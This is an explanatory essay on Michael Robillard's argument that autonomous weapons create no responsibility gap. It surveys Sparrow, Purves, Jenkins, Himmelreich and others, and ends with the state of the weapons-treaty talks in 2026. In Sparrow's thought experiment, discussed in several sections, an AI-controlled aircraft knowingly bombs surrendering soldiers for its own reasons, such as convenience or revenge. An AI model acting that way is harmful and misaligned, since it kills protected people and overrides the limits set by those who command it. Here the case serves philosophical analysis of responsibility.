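# Robillard's "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" and the responsibility gap

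## Why do some philosophers think autonomous weapons are wrong in principle?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few weapons in service already meet this definition in a narrow way. For example, American and British warships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally a human operator identifies the threats and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which its computer picks the targets and shoots. Armed forces are interested in weapons with much more autonomy, and a group of non-governmental organisations is campaigning for a treaty to prevent this.

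Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies to two groups of philosophers who hold that autonomous weapons are morally objectionable in principle. Such an objection would hold however accurate the weapon was and however well its owners used it. The worry that a machine will mistake a farmer for a fighter is not an objection in principle, because better sensors might prevent the mistake. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer a test in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. An objection is one of principle if it would still count against using autonomous weapons even when they would win a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops.

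Both groups draw on just war theory, which concerns when and how a war can be morally fought, and especially on *jus in bello*, the moral rules for conduct within a war, such as sparing civilians and soldiers who surrender. These rules apply to moral agents, beings that can act on moral reasons and so deserve praise or blame for what they do. They also presuppose a distinction between causal and moral responsibility. Anything that helped to bring about a harm is causally responsible for it, so a worn brake cable can be causally responsible for a death. The cable is not morally responsible, because that would mean being open to blame or having to answer for the death.

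### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. It refers to a harm for which someone ought to be morally responsible but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias observed that the operator is ordinarily responsible for a machine that runs as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that does not, so responsibility follows control. This pattern breaks down when a machine rewrites its own rules while it works. In one of his examples, a lift system that has adapted itself to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that failure, and no operator chose it. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would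 have to face the gap.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) drew a stricter conclusion for war, arguing that it is unethical to send an autonomous weapon into battle if no one can justly be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow was concerned with future machines that would act on reasons. Those reasons would depend on internal states that worked like beliefs, desires and values, and the machine could revise those states by learning. He thought the missiles of his day, which could follow or pick out a target within narrow limits, raised no new moral questions. He declined to say whether the future machines would be autonomous in the full philosophical sense. But the rest of his argument depends on a link he asserted between autonomy and responsibility, which is that no one else is responsible for an agent's actions to the extent that they come from the agent's own ends.

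Sparrow then describes an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The machine attacks with full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, that the killing will frighten the soldiers who see it, or that it is avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

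Sparrow argues that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, and he rejects the reply that a war can contain a few crimes without culprits and still be just. He gives several grounds. Accepting responsibility for the decision to kill is the least respect that one side owes the other, and an army that fails to do so treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of *jus in bello*, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, mean little unless we can say who is bound by them. And if courts could never identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecutions would collapse and armies would behave worse. Sparrow's objection is to weapons whose nature typically leaves no one to blame, and he accepts that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault.

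The candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and he rejects each of them in turn.

If the programmers were negligent, they are to blame. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it has taken on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its designers did not predict or encourage, which Sparrow takes to be part of what "autonomous" means. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

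The commanding officer looks like a better choice, but Sparrow doubts that an officer can fairly be held responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Armies already hold officers responsible for other weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that the same may hold for any weapon whose autonomy consists only in being somewhat unpredictable. But the makers of the weapons he has in mind promote them as smarter and more reliable than ordinary munitions, so their autonomy cannot simply be a tendency to miss. These weapons choose their targets, and an officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more freely the machine chooses, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision that he or she did not control.

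This is the most delicate step in the argument. Sparrow needs the weapon to be able to attack the wrong people in some sense beyond that in which a shell could drift in the wind, and he concedes that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to blame, and he expects machines to occupy a similar middle region between tool and person. A reader who doubts that this region exists will see no reason to stop holding the officer responsible.

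The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow reasons that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fit object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. So a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished. He argues that docking a robot's wages, restricting its movements, sending shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered. This assumes that the most plausible theories of punishment require suffering. The suffering must also be morally serious, so friction in unoiled gears, which would not satisfy a victim's family, is not enough. It must make sense to feel sympathy for the machine, and if the machine later proved to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a grave wrong and owed it compensation.

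Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, though he does not try to prove it. He adds that building one that did would defeat the purpose, because armies want robots so that they can fight without risking their soldiers' lives, and a robot that could suffer in this way would be a soldier whose death mattered as much as a human's. His standard is open to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the matter partly as an engineering problem, and says that a military robot that will sometimes err should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them. A robot could perhaps do that without feeling anything, in which case it would meet The Gradient's requirement but not Sparrow's.

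Sparrow accepts that having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects military competition to end the practice, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and the radio links that supervision requires are an obvious target for enemy jamming. He also thinks that a final human decision does not always settle who is responsible. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame, because the pilot was relying on the computer's classification.

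On this argument, deploying these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the commanding officer. An army wrongs the victims if it holds nobody responsible for their deaths, but if it declares the officer responsible for everything the weapon does, it may punish the officer for acts that he or she could not control.

Purves and Jenkins, who co-wrote the other work Robillard attacks, were not satisfied with this argument. Skerker and colleagues recount their point that if an autonomous weapon never made a mistake, it would be mysterious why the lack of anyone to blame for its mistakes should matter. Their objection has force against the surrender case, which involves wrongdoing. It has less force against Sparrow's underlying premise that someone must be answerable for every death in war, including the lawful ones.

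### Moral judgment and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons in 2015. They wanted objections that would still hold if the technology improved and that would not also apply to driverless cars.

The first concerns moral judgment. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post that examines the paper, reduces it to three lines:

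1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment can be codified, that is, written out as an exhaustive set of principles.
2. Moral judgment cannot be codified.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second line of argument has a long history in philosophy. John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that good moral judgment depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who do believe in principles often say that applying them takes a sensitivity to circumstances that the principles do not supply. Purves and his co-authors leave open what this sensitivity is. It might be conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together,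 but they hold that a programmed computer could have none of these.

The first argument, that morality cannot be written down as rules, has held up less well. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that a machine learning system can infer patterns of judgment from many examples without anyone stating the rules. Most advanced AI systems are now built on this kind of learning, and do not work through a list of moral instructions. This does not show that such a system exercises moral judgment, since it might only produce the verdicts that a person with good judgment would give, but the impossibility of writing morality down is not enough to rule out that it does.

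Critics can also question why moral judgment should matter so much, without disputing either premise. A soldier can go wrong by misreading the facts, by drawing the wrong moral conclusion from them, or by carrying out a sound decision badly, for example too late. The 2015 paper concedes that machines may come to make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the point with invented numbers. If a human soldier with sound moral judgment, but slow and fallible in the field, picks an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time, it is hard to insist on sending the soldier.

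Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection is that it matters why a combatant kills, as well as whom. Motives have mattered in just war theory since Augustine, and the theory traditionally requires those who go to war to have a right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this concern to the individual fighter. On the leading accounts, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard a consideration as counting in favour of an act. They argue that a machine has neither, so even when it attacks the right person, it does not do so for the right reason.

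Some philosophers compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in cruelty and may obey every rule of war, but he does not treat the fact that his actions kill people as a reason for restraint. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight even if he never shot anyone he should have spared, and these philosophers think an autonomous weapon deserves the same unease. They acknowledge that armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but they think the widespread use of autonomous weapons would be more like recruiting sociopaths in large numbers than like tolerating the few who slip through.

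The comparison captures something that accuracy figures leave out, but its weakness is that real soldiers are not all well motivated. Purves and Jenkins later admitted, writing with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so it will never kill out of hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) builds on this point to argue that machines incapable of bad motives are preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones.

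The 2015 paper describes its objection as a strong *pro tanto* reason against autonomous weapons, meaning a reason that always counts but can be outweighed. It does not call for an absolute ban. One of its examples is a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. The objection would apply to this mine because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine doesn't choose at all. But the mine would also spare civilians whom an ordinary mine would maim, and that benefit could outweigh the objection.

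### Respect for the enemy

In 2016 Sparrow offered another argument, which relies less on blame. He borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the idea that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be directed at him as a person. When a machine picks the target, Sparrow suggested, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die, so the required relationship between people is missing. He acknowledged that if the machine is only a tool, the relationship may hold between the target and the officer who launched it, much as it does when an officer fires a cruise missile at people without knowing who they are. He therefore argued that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared conventions, as with the treatment of corpses, and he took widespread public revulsion at the idea of killer robots as evidence that using them expresses contempt.

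Jenkins and Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept is "illusory". They added that using an autonomous weapon is consistent with respect, as most people understand it, when it would kill fewer civilians than ordinary troops would. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defended the idea that some means of waging war are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues were not persuaded that autonomous weapons are among them. They noted that poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, while a missile causes no more suffering when a computer chooses its target than when a person does.

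## What does Robillard argue, and what would it mean for a ban?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard, a military ethicist who served in Iraq, argues that Sparrow's view of the weapon is incoherent. Sparrow excuses the programmers and the commanding officer because the machine makes its own choices, then excuses the machine because it isn't the sort of thing anyone can blame. Robillard argues that a weapon that makes genuine decisions must be morally responsible for them. He finds the same mistake in the objections of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser.

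He later wrote the argument out step by step for the US Naval Academy. There Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon either is a genuine agent that makes its own decisions or it is not.
2. If it is, it bears the responsibility for its targeting decisions.
3. In that case it also has rights, or at least interests, that deserve moral concern.
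4. If it is not, it bears no responsibility, which falls on the people who design, deploy and use it, as in any other collective action.
5. There is nowhere else for responsibility to lie.
6. Therefore autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap.

Robillard calls this a disjunctive syllogism, which has the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Strictly speaking, it is an argument by cases, because he rules out neither option and reaches the same conclusion from both.

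The distinction matters because Robillard also believes that no machine will ever be a genuine agent, and a reader could easily mistake this belief for one of his premises. He thinks that no computer program, however powerful, will ever be conscious, and that appealing to deep neural networks or emergence explains consciousness no better than appealing to "magic". He presents this as a personal conviction and offers little argument for it. If he is wrong, the six steps are unaffected, because a conscious machine that made its own decisions would be responsible for them. Only the title of the 2017 article depends on the conviction, since it is true only if no robot is an agent. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a 2017 post on an Oxford ethics blog, Robillard readily conceded that he might be mistaken about what such machines are.

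According to the Oxford summary, Robillard defines an agent in the morally relevant sense as something that can guide itself by moral reasons and reasons for belief, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. This makes the second step true by definition. The fourth step covers everything short of a full moral agent, so it has to hold for a very wide range of weapons, including a machine that plans an attack skilfully but cannot grasp why it should spare anyone.

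### The surrender case on each branch

Suppose that Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, is a genuine agent. Then it has committed a war crime. Robillard holds that it would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, like any other agent in the chain of events. A commander who had encouraged it to take no prisoners would share the blame, as he would if the pilot were human.

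If an aircraft has interests, as Robillard's third step requires, punishment could take something away from it. Sparrow would still object that nobody can punish an aircraft, because he thinks punishment requires suffering serious enough to earn our sympathy. The two philosophers are closer on the moral consequences of owning such a machine. Robillard warns that switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong, and Sparrow had already observed that such a robot would be one more soldier whose death mattered.

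Now suppose the aircraft is not an agent. Then parts of Sparrow's story cannot be literally true, because nothing on board wanted revenge or decided that prisoners were too much trouble. The software classified the column as a target, and the aircraft bombed it. On Robillard's view, each person involved is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted differently. The manufacturer knew about the danger if it sold the software after test flights had shown that it did not respond to white flags. If a commander sent the aircraft against a collapsing army without asking whether it could recognise a surrender, the commander should have known that it might bomb soldiers who were surrendering.

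The attack may also have been one that no rational person could have foreseen. Robillard calls this a genuine accident and accepts that nobody is to blame. People caused the deaths without being morally responsible for them, as can happen when any weapon malfunctions unforeseeably. He does not regard this as a troubling responsibility gap, because nobody who ought to have been responsible has escaped responsibility.

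Sparrow also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, so he and Robillard disagree about how to classify the surprises that a learning weapon produces. Sparrow attributes them to the weapon's autonomy, whereas Robillard attributes them to the "epistemic blindspots" of any large joint undertaking, in which no participant can see everything the others are doing. Robillard's position is stronger if the surprises are frequent, because people who knew that a weapon regularly did unexpected things could hardly call the next one an accident.

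### The weapon as an institution

Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon is a social institution in physical form, not an agent. An institution, in this sense, is a set of procedures that a group of people uses to make decisions. A welfare office, for instance, has rules for deciding who receives a benefit, and those rules are the same whether clerks or a computer apply them. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference whether a procedure runs as software or in "an office building full of workers". In his view, the weapon's apparent decisions result from plans that designers, programmers and officers have made together.

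He illustrated this in a 2018 New York Times article, *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, with a group of people who carry out by hand exactly the same procedure as a killer robot's program. One soldier might compare two numbers and pass on the larger, while another checks a figure against a table, until somebody at the end of the line fires. Robillard asks whether this army would be any less morally problematic than the robot. If not, the moral problem must come from the procedure and the people who chose to follow it, rather than from the use of a machine.

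The comparison works only if the soldiers do nothing except follow the procedure. Real soldiers might notice that the people ahead of them are surrendering and refuse to pass on the next number. Replacing the soldiers with software removes this safeguard, even if the procedure stays the same, because a program contains nobody who could notice and refuse. Robillard could answer that this affects only how often things go wrong, and so is not an objection in principle.

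His account also fits hand-written rules better than it fits learning systems. He describes programmers "whose intentions are written into the system software", but the developers of a learning system choose its training data, goal and tests. They do not write the rule by which it recognises a target, and they may be unable to say what that rule is. Some people conclude that such systems have emergent properties, which do not reduce to the properties of their parts. Robillard replies that if these properties made the robot an agent, it would be accountable for what it did, and he doubts that they do. A large organisation often produces results that none of its members wanted, and he thinks we should treat the weapon's unwanted results in the same way, so he does not need to claim that somebody intended each thing the weapon does. In the newspaper article he compares such results with the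 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the BP oil spill, where it was hard to divide responsibility among those involved.

The choice between treating the weapon as an agent and treating it as an institution also provides a reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. If the weapon is an agent, it can respond to moral reasons, so it can act for the right ones. If it is an institution, it has no motives, and the reasons that matter are those of the people who set its targeting rules and sent it into battle. They may have acted out of concern for civilians or with indifference to them. On this view the comparison with a sociopathic soldier fails, because the weapon, unlike the soldier, is not a person who ought to care about killing. The argument that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules also matters less, since people exercise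 that judgment when they decide what the weapon may attack and where.

A defender of the objection could say that these people settle on their reasons too early, perhaps months before the attack and without knowing anything about the person who dies. But soldiers who lay a minefield or shell a distant position may know just as little about the people they kill. To single out autonomous weapons, the defender would have to show that the machine's selection of a target is a choice that needs its own reason, which Robillard denies.

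Robillard attributes similar views to the philosophers Susanne Burri, who wrote *In Defense of Killer Robots*, and Steve Kershnar, who wrote the 2013 chapter *Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem*.

### Why he thinks talk of gaps is dangerous

Robillard believes the idea of a responsibility gap is harmful as well as mistaken. If autonomous weapons were agents, the idea would distract us from the possibility that we were wronging them, and if they are not, it gives the people who build and use them an excuse. He wants everyone who contributed to an unexpected death in war to ask what they did and how to prevent another. An engineer who believes that the machine's behaviour has nothing to do with human decisions has less reason to ask these questions.

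In his essay for the Naval Academy, Robillard extends the complaint to the vocabulary of military policy. He thinks phrases such as "out-of-the-loop" and "fully autonomous" suggest that people are no longer involved, when they have only acted earlier. He wants weapons designers to have the habits of care we expect of doctors and lawyers.

This is a prediction about how people will behave, and Robillard cites no evidence that engineers who hear about responsibility gaps become careless. The excuse also doesn't follow from Sparrow's argument. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy weapons if nobody can be held responsible for what those weapons do, so on his view anyone who deploys one has already done something wrong. The danger is greater with a position like Matthias's, on which society keeps using the machines and has to accept the gap.

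### What exactly would a ban prohibit?

If Robillard is right, one argument for banning autonomous weapons fails, but others remain. A treaty could still be based solely on worries that the weapons will spread or that states will abuse them. He calls these worries contingent, meaning that they depend on what people do with the technology.

His New York Times article raises further doubts about a ban. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence companies had signed an open letter calling on the United Nations to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted the same. Robillard questioned the campaigners' assumption that a ban would make the world better overall, since the weapons might also serve a just cause. He also doubted that human control could disappear from a weapon that humans had designed and launched, and that it was easy to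 identify what should be banned.

He illustrates this last point with the army that follows the robot's procedure by hand. He asks whether that army should also be illegal if the robot is, and how anyone would write the law. Existing weapons make the boundary harder to draw. A landmine in a sense selects its victim. The Israeli Harpy missile is launched without a specific target and circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The campaigners were not mainly thinking of either weapon.

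Lawmakers can write a ban without solving this puzzle, because they can define what they prohibit by its effects. The laws of war already forbid killing people who have surrendered, so Robillard's army would break the law if its procedure led it to bomb them. Some treaties define a weapon by the injury it causes. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that protocol is often cited as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon.

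A ban can also be based on the absence of human control. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines covers mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but not those that a soldier watches and sets off deliberately. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could permit Robillard's army while prohibiting the robot, because the army has people at every stage who can choose to stop.

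Robillard would reply that people control the robot too, through its design and deployment. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops this idea. Drawing on a precedent from medicine, it suggests that an "advance control directive" could record, before the weapon goes into action, the slow deliberation that responsibility requires. But a person can be responsible for something without controlling it. A driver who jumps out of a moving car no longer controls it, yet is responsible for whatever it hits. A government can therefore accept Robillard's claim that people are responsible for everything these weapons do, and still insist that somebody must be able to intervene while the weapons are operating.

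### The state of the law in late 2026

Diplomats have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, gives the details. The experts' description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. This is a workable definition of what to regulate, though it does not settle what to forbid.

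The experts also agreed that these weapons should operate under a responsible human chain of command. States should limit the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, and should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. The experts wrote that responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine. Robillard would agree about any weapon that is not an agent, but the experts did not need a theory of agency to reach that conclusion.

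They did not agree on any new prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be useful even if Robillard is right, because it would remove many cases in which people could plausibly say they had not foreseen the harm.

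At a review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the convention's members did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Instead, they asked the experts to draft a document whose legal status remains open. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts must report in 2028 and recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol. The experts will meet for ten days a year and must work by consensus, so a single country can block the result.

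Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban, and the United States was among the opponents, according to a news report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the midpoint of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Non-governmental organisations called the conference's outcome disappointing, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called it a significant step forward. The Red Cross sided with the critics, regretting the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). It published its president's 24 November speech to the UN Security Council under a title declaring that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

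The United States had argued for a non-binding text, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Support for negotiations is much broader in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Any protocol would bind only the states that join it.

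The US Defense Department has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version still counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even when an operator can override it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department's definitions need an update because the push to put artificial intelligence into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel approved rules on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

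Meanwhile, the department is reorganising itself to use more of these systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to bring together and improve the military's drone operations. The command was still taking shape in early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had received a timetable for the next steps.

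## Can a weapon be more than a tool and less than a responsible agent?

Robillard's argument begins with the claim that a weapon either is an agent or is not one. This is logically true, but the two options cover every case only if "agent" keeps one meaning throughout. A weapon that is not a full moral agent need not be as simple as a hammer, just as someone who is not an adult need not be a baby.

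If Robillard uses "agent" in the weak sense, for anything that forms aims and makes decisions, he has to show that whatever makes decisions is responsible for them. In the strong sense, which his own definition uses, only moral agents count, so he has to show that people can always answer for the actions of anything else. Either way, he has to rule out the possibility of a weapon that really makes decisions for which neither it nor anyone else is responsible.

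In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard says it is incoherent for a weapon to be more than a tool and less than a responsible agent. In his Oxford post he calls such a machine a "weird moral chimera", and in 2025 he objected to the terms "quasi-agents" and "quasi-decisions". But it is not a contradiction to say that something decides and is not to blame, since people often say this about children.

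### Child soldiers and the middle region

Sparrow used the example of child soldiers ten years before Robillard's article. Children in combat can make a wide range of decisions, and Sparrow thought them much more autonomous than any robot of the time. Yet he held that it is inappropriate to punish them, because they cannot grasp the full moral significance of what they do and so cannot see how the punishment relates to the crime. Their commanders do not control them either, because a child sent to kill one person might kill someone else. Sparrow attributed this possibility to the child's ability to act independently, not to unreliability, and pointed out that a child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

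Sparrow uses the example to describe a region between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Things with little or no autonomy can cause a death, but if anyone is responsible for it, it is the person who put them in a position to cause it. Full moral agents answer for their own actions and have moral claims on the rest of us. Between the two, Sparrow places beings with internal states that work as ends of their own. We can no longer attribute their actions to whoever set them in motion, but they are not developed enough to be fully responsible themselves. Both boundaries of the region are blurred. Sparrow could easily imagine machines entering it but found it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

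Robillard and Sparrow agree that people are responsible for how they use a simple weapon, and that a machine that was a full moral agent would be responsible for itself. They disagree about what happens in between, as a weapon gradually becomes more autonomous. Sparrow thinks the commander stops being responsible for the weapon's choices before the weapon becomes responsible for them, so for a range of weapons nobody is responsible. Robillard thinks there is no such gap, because the weapon's responsibility would increase in step with its autonomy. Sparrow's own remark that autonomy and responsibility "go hand in hand" fits Robillard's view better than Sparrow's. Sparrow's view requires a degree of autonomy that is enough to excuse the commander but too little to blame the machine, and his main evidence that it exists is the case of child soldiers.

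Sparrow also anticipated something like Robillard's either/or. He wrote that in practice we try to close the middle region by stipulating that everything belongs either below it or above it, and that the example of children shows why this is not always convincing. This offers an answer to Robillard, though Sparrow wrote it before Robillard's article appeared. Sparrow does not appear to have published a direct reply since. His 2016 essay *Robots and Respect*, which Jenkins and Purves answered under the same title, also predates the article.

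### Who answers for a child or a dog?

Robillard could reply that adults are held responsible for child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. Sparrow leaves some room for this reply, saying in a note that other people can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, for example by assisting it or creating the circumstances in which it acts. But Lubanga was charged with recruiting and using the children, not with the killings they carried out. Someone whose brother was shot by a child soldier might know who recruited the child and still ask who is responsible for the shooting.

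Alternatively, Robillard could say that children are responsible to the degree that they are autonomous. This is plausible for a fifteen-year-old who shoots a prisoner, but much less so for a six-year-old, who still makes decisions.

Trained animals may be a better example for Robillard. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes an argument by the philosopher Sebastian Köhler, who compares using AI systems to using police dogs and racehorses. A police dog in some sense chooses whom to bite. When it bites a bystander, we do not hold the dog morally responsible, but we do ask whether the trainer and the handler took proper precautions, and whether the job justified the risk of using a dog. If nobody failed in these duties, Köhler treats the bite as an accident. On this view, an instrument's ability to make choices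 does not excuse the people who use it.

The comparison with a dog supports Robillard's conclusion but undermines his premise that whatever genuinely decides is responsible for its decisions. A dog chooses whom to bite, yet it is not responsible for that choice. Robillard could reply that a dog does not genuinely decide anything, but he would need a reason other than its lack of responsibility. Otherwise "genuine decision" just means a decision for which the decision-maker is responsible, and the premise is true only by definition. He would do better to drop the premise, since his conclusion requires only that people remain responsible for what such a weapon does.

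Sparrow might answer that a police dog belongs near the boundary between tools and his middle category, because its handler is usually close by, knows roughly what it will do and can often call it off. A weapon that spends hours out of contact and plans its own attack is more like a child with a rifle than a dog on a lead.

### Controlling the risk without controlling the strike

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes the fullest attempt to show that people stay responsible even for weapons that are more than tools but less than responsible agents. He uses the term "merely minimal agents" for things that form beliefs, make decisions and act, but cannot be responsible for what they do. He uses "decide" in an undemanding sense, as when a driverless car decides to stop because a light is about to turn red. He assumes that autonomous weapons are minimal agents and does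 not defend the assumption against Robillard, whom he mentions only in two footnotes.

Himmelreich then defines a responsibility gap. One exists if and only if three conditions hold:

1. A minimal agent does something.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. If a human being had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and landslides because they are not anyone's actions. But Himmelreich admits in a note that the definition seems to include too much, because animals are minimal agents too. If a wild bear kills a hiker, all three conditions hold, yet few people would see the kind of moral problem that worries Sparrow. Himmelreich takes this as a reason to ask why gaps should matter at all. For the sake of argument, he grants that they matter when the minimal agent is a weapon.

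According to Oimann, writers who compare autonomous weapons to conventional weapons mostly deny that there is a responsibility gap, while those who compare them to human soldiers mostly believe there is one. Oimann mentions Robillard alongside the first group. Himmelreich is an exception, since he likens the weapon to a subordinate soldier but still denies the gap. He thinks a commander can be responsible for what subordinates do.

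The usual objection is that the commander did not control what the weapon bombed. To test it, Himmelreich gives "control" an exact meaning. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that he can give such that:

- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

This standard is demanding, because an order that merely makes an outcome more likely does not meet it. Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. He controlled whether the compound was bombed. If he instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular lorry, he did not control whether it bombed that lorry, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to bomb something else, or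 nothing.

He did control whether the weapon went out on a patrol that might end in a bombing. Himmelreich calls the attack on the lorry a particular outcome and the patrol with its possible bombings a probabilistic outcome. He argues that control over the probabilistic outcome is enough to meet the control requirement for responsibility.

His main illustration is a case he calls Random Killing. A killer has two victims at his mercy and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He switches it on, and the first victim dies. The killer had no control over which victim died, but he controlled whether one of them would, and it would be absurd to excuse him because the machine made the selection.

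One difference between a commander and this killer is that the killer wants somebody dead, whereas the commander may hope that no innocent person is hurt. Himmelreich answers with another case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted neither death, but he must still answer for the decision to take the risk, even though he may not deserve blame. By the same reasoning, Himmelreich argues, a commander who sends out a weapon accepts both the risk that it will mistake surrendering soldiers for fighters and the risk that it will form a malicious aim, like the vengeful aircraft in Sparrow's story.

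The other difference is that the killer knows someone will die, while a commander may think a wrongful strike unlikely. This difference can shrink over repeated attacks. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the wrong people each time it attacks, and a commander sends it on 50 attacks, with errors independent between attacks. The chance that all 50 go right is 0.995^50, or about 78 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 22 per cent. Over 500 attacks it is about 92 per cent. A commander who orders a campaign of that length is almost in the killer's position, because he can be nearly certain that there will be victims, even though he cannot say who they will be.

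This calculation depends on whether the errors are independent. If a single software fault would make either all of the first 50 attacks go wrong or none of them, the chance of any wrongful strike would be only 0.5 per cent, but the fault would cause 50 wrongful strikes.

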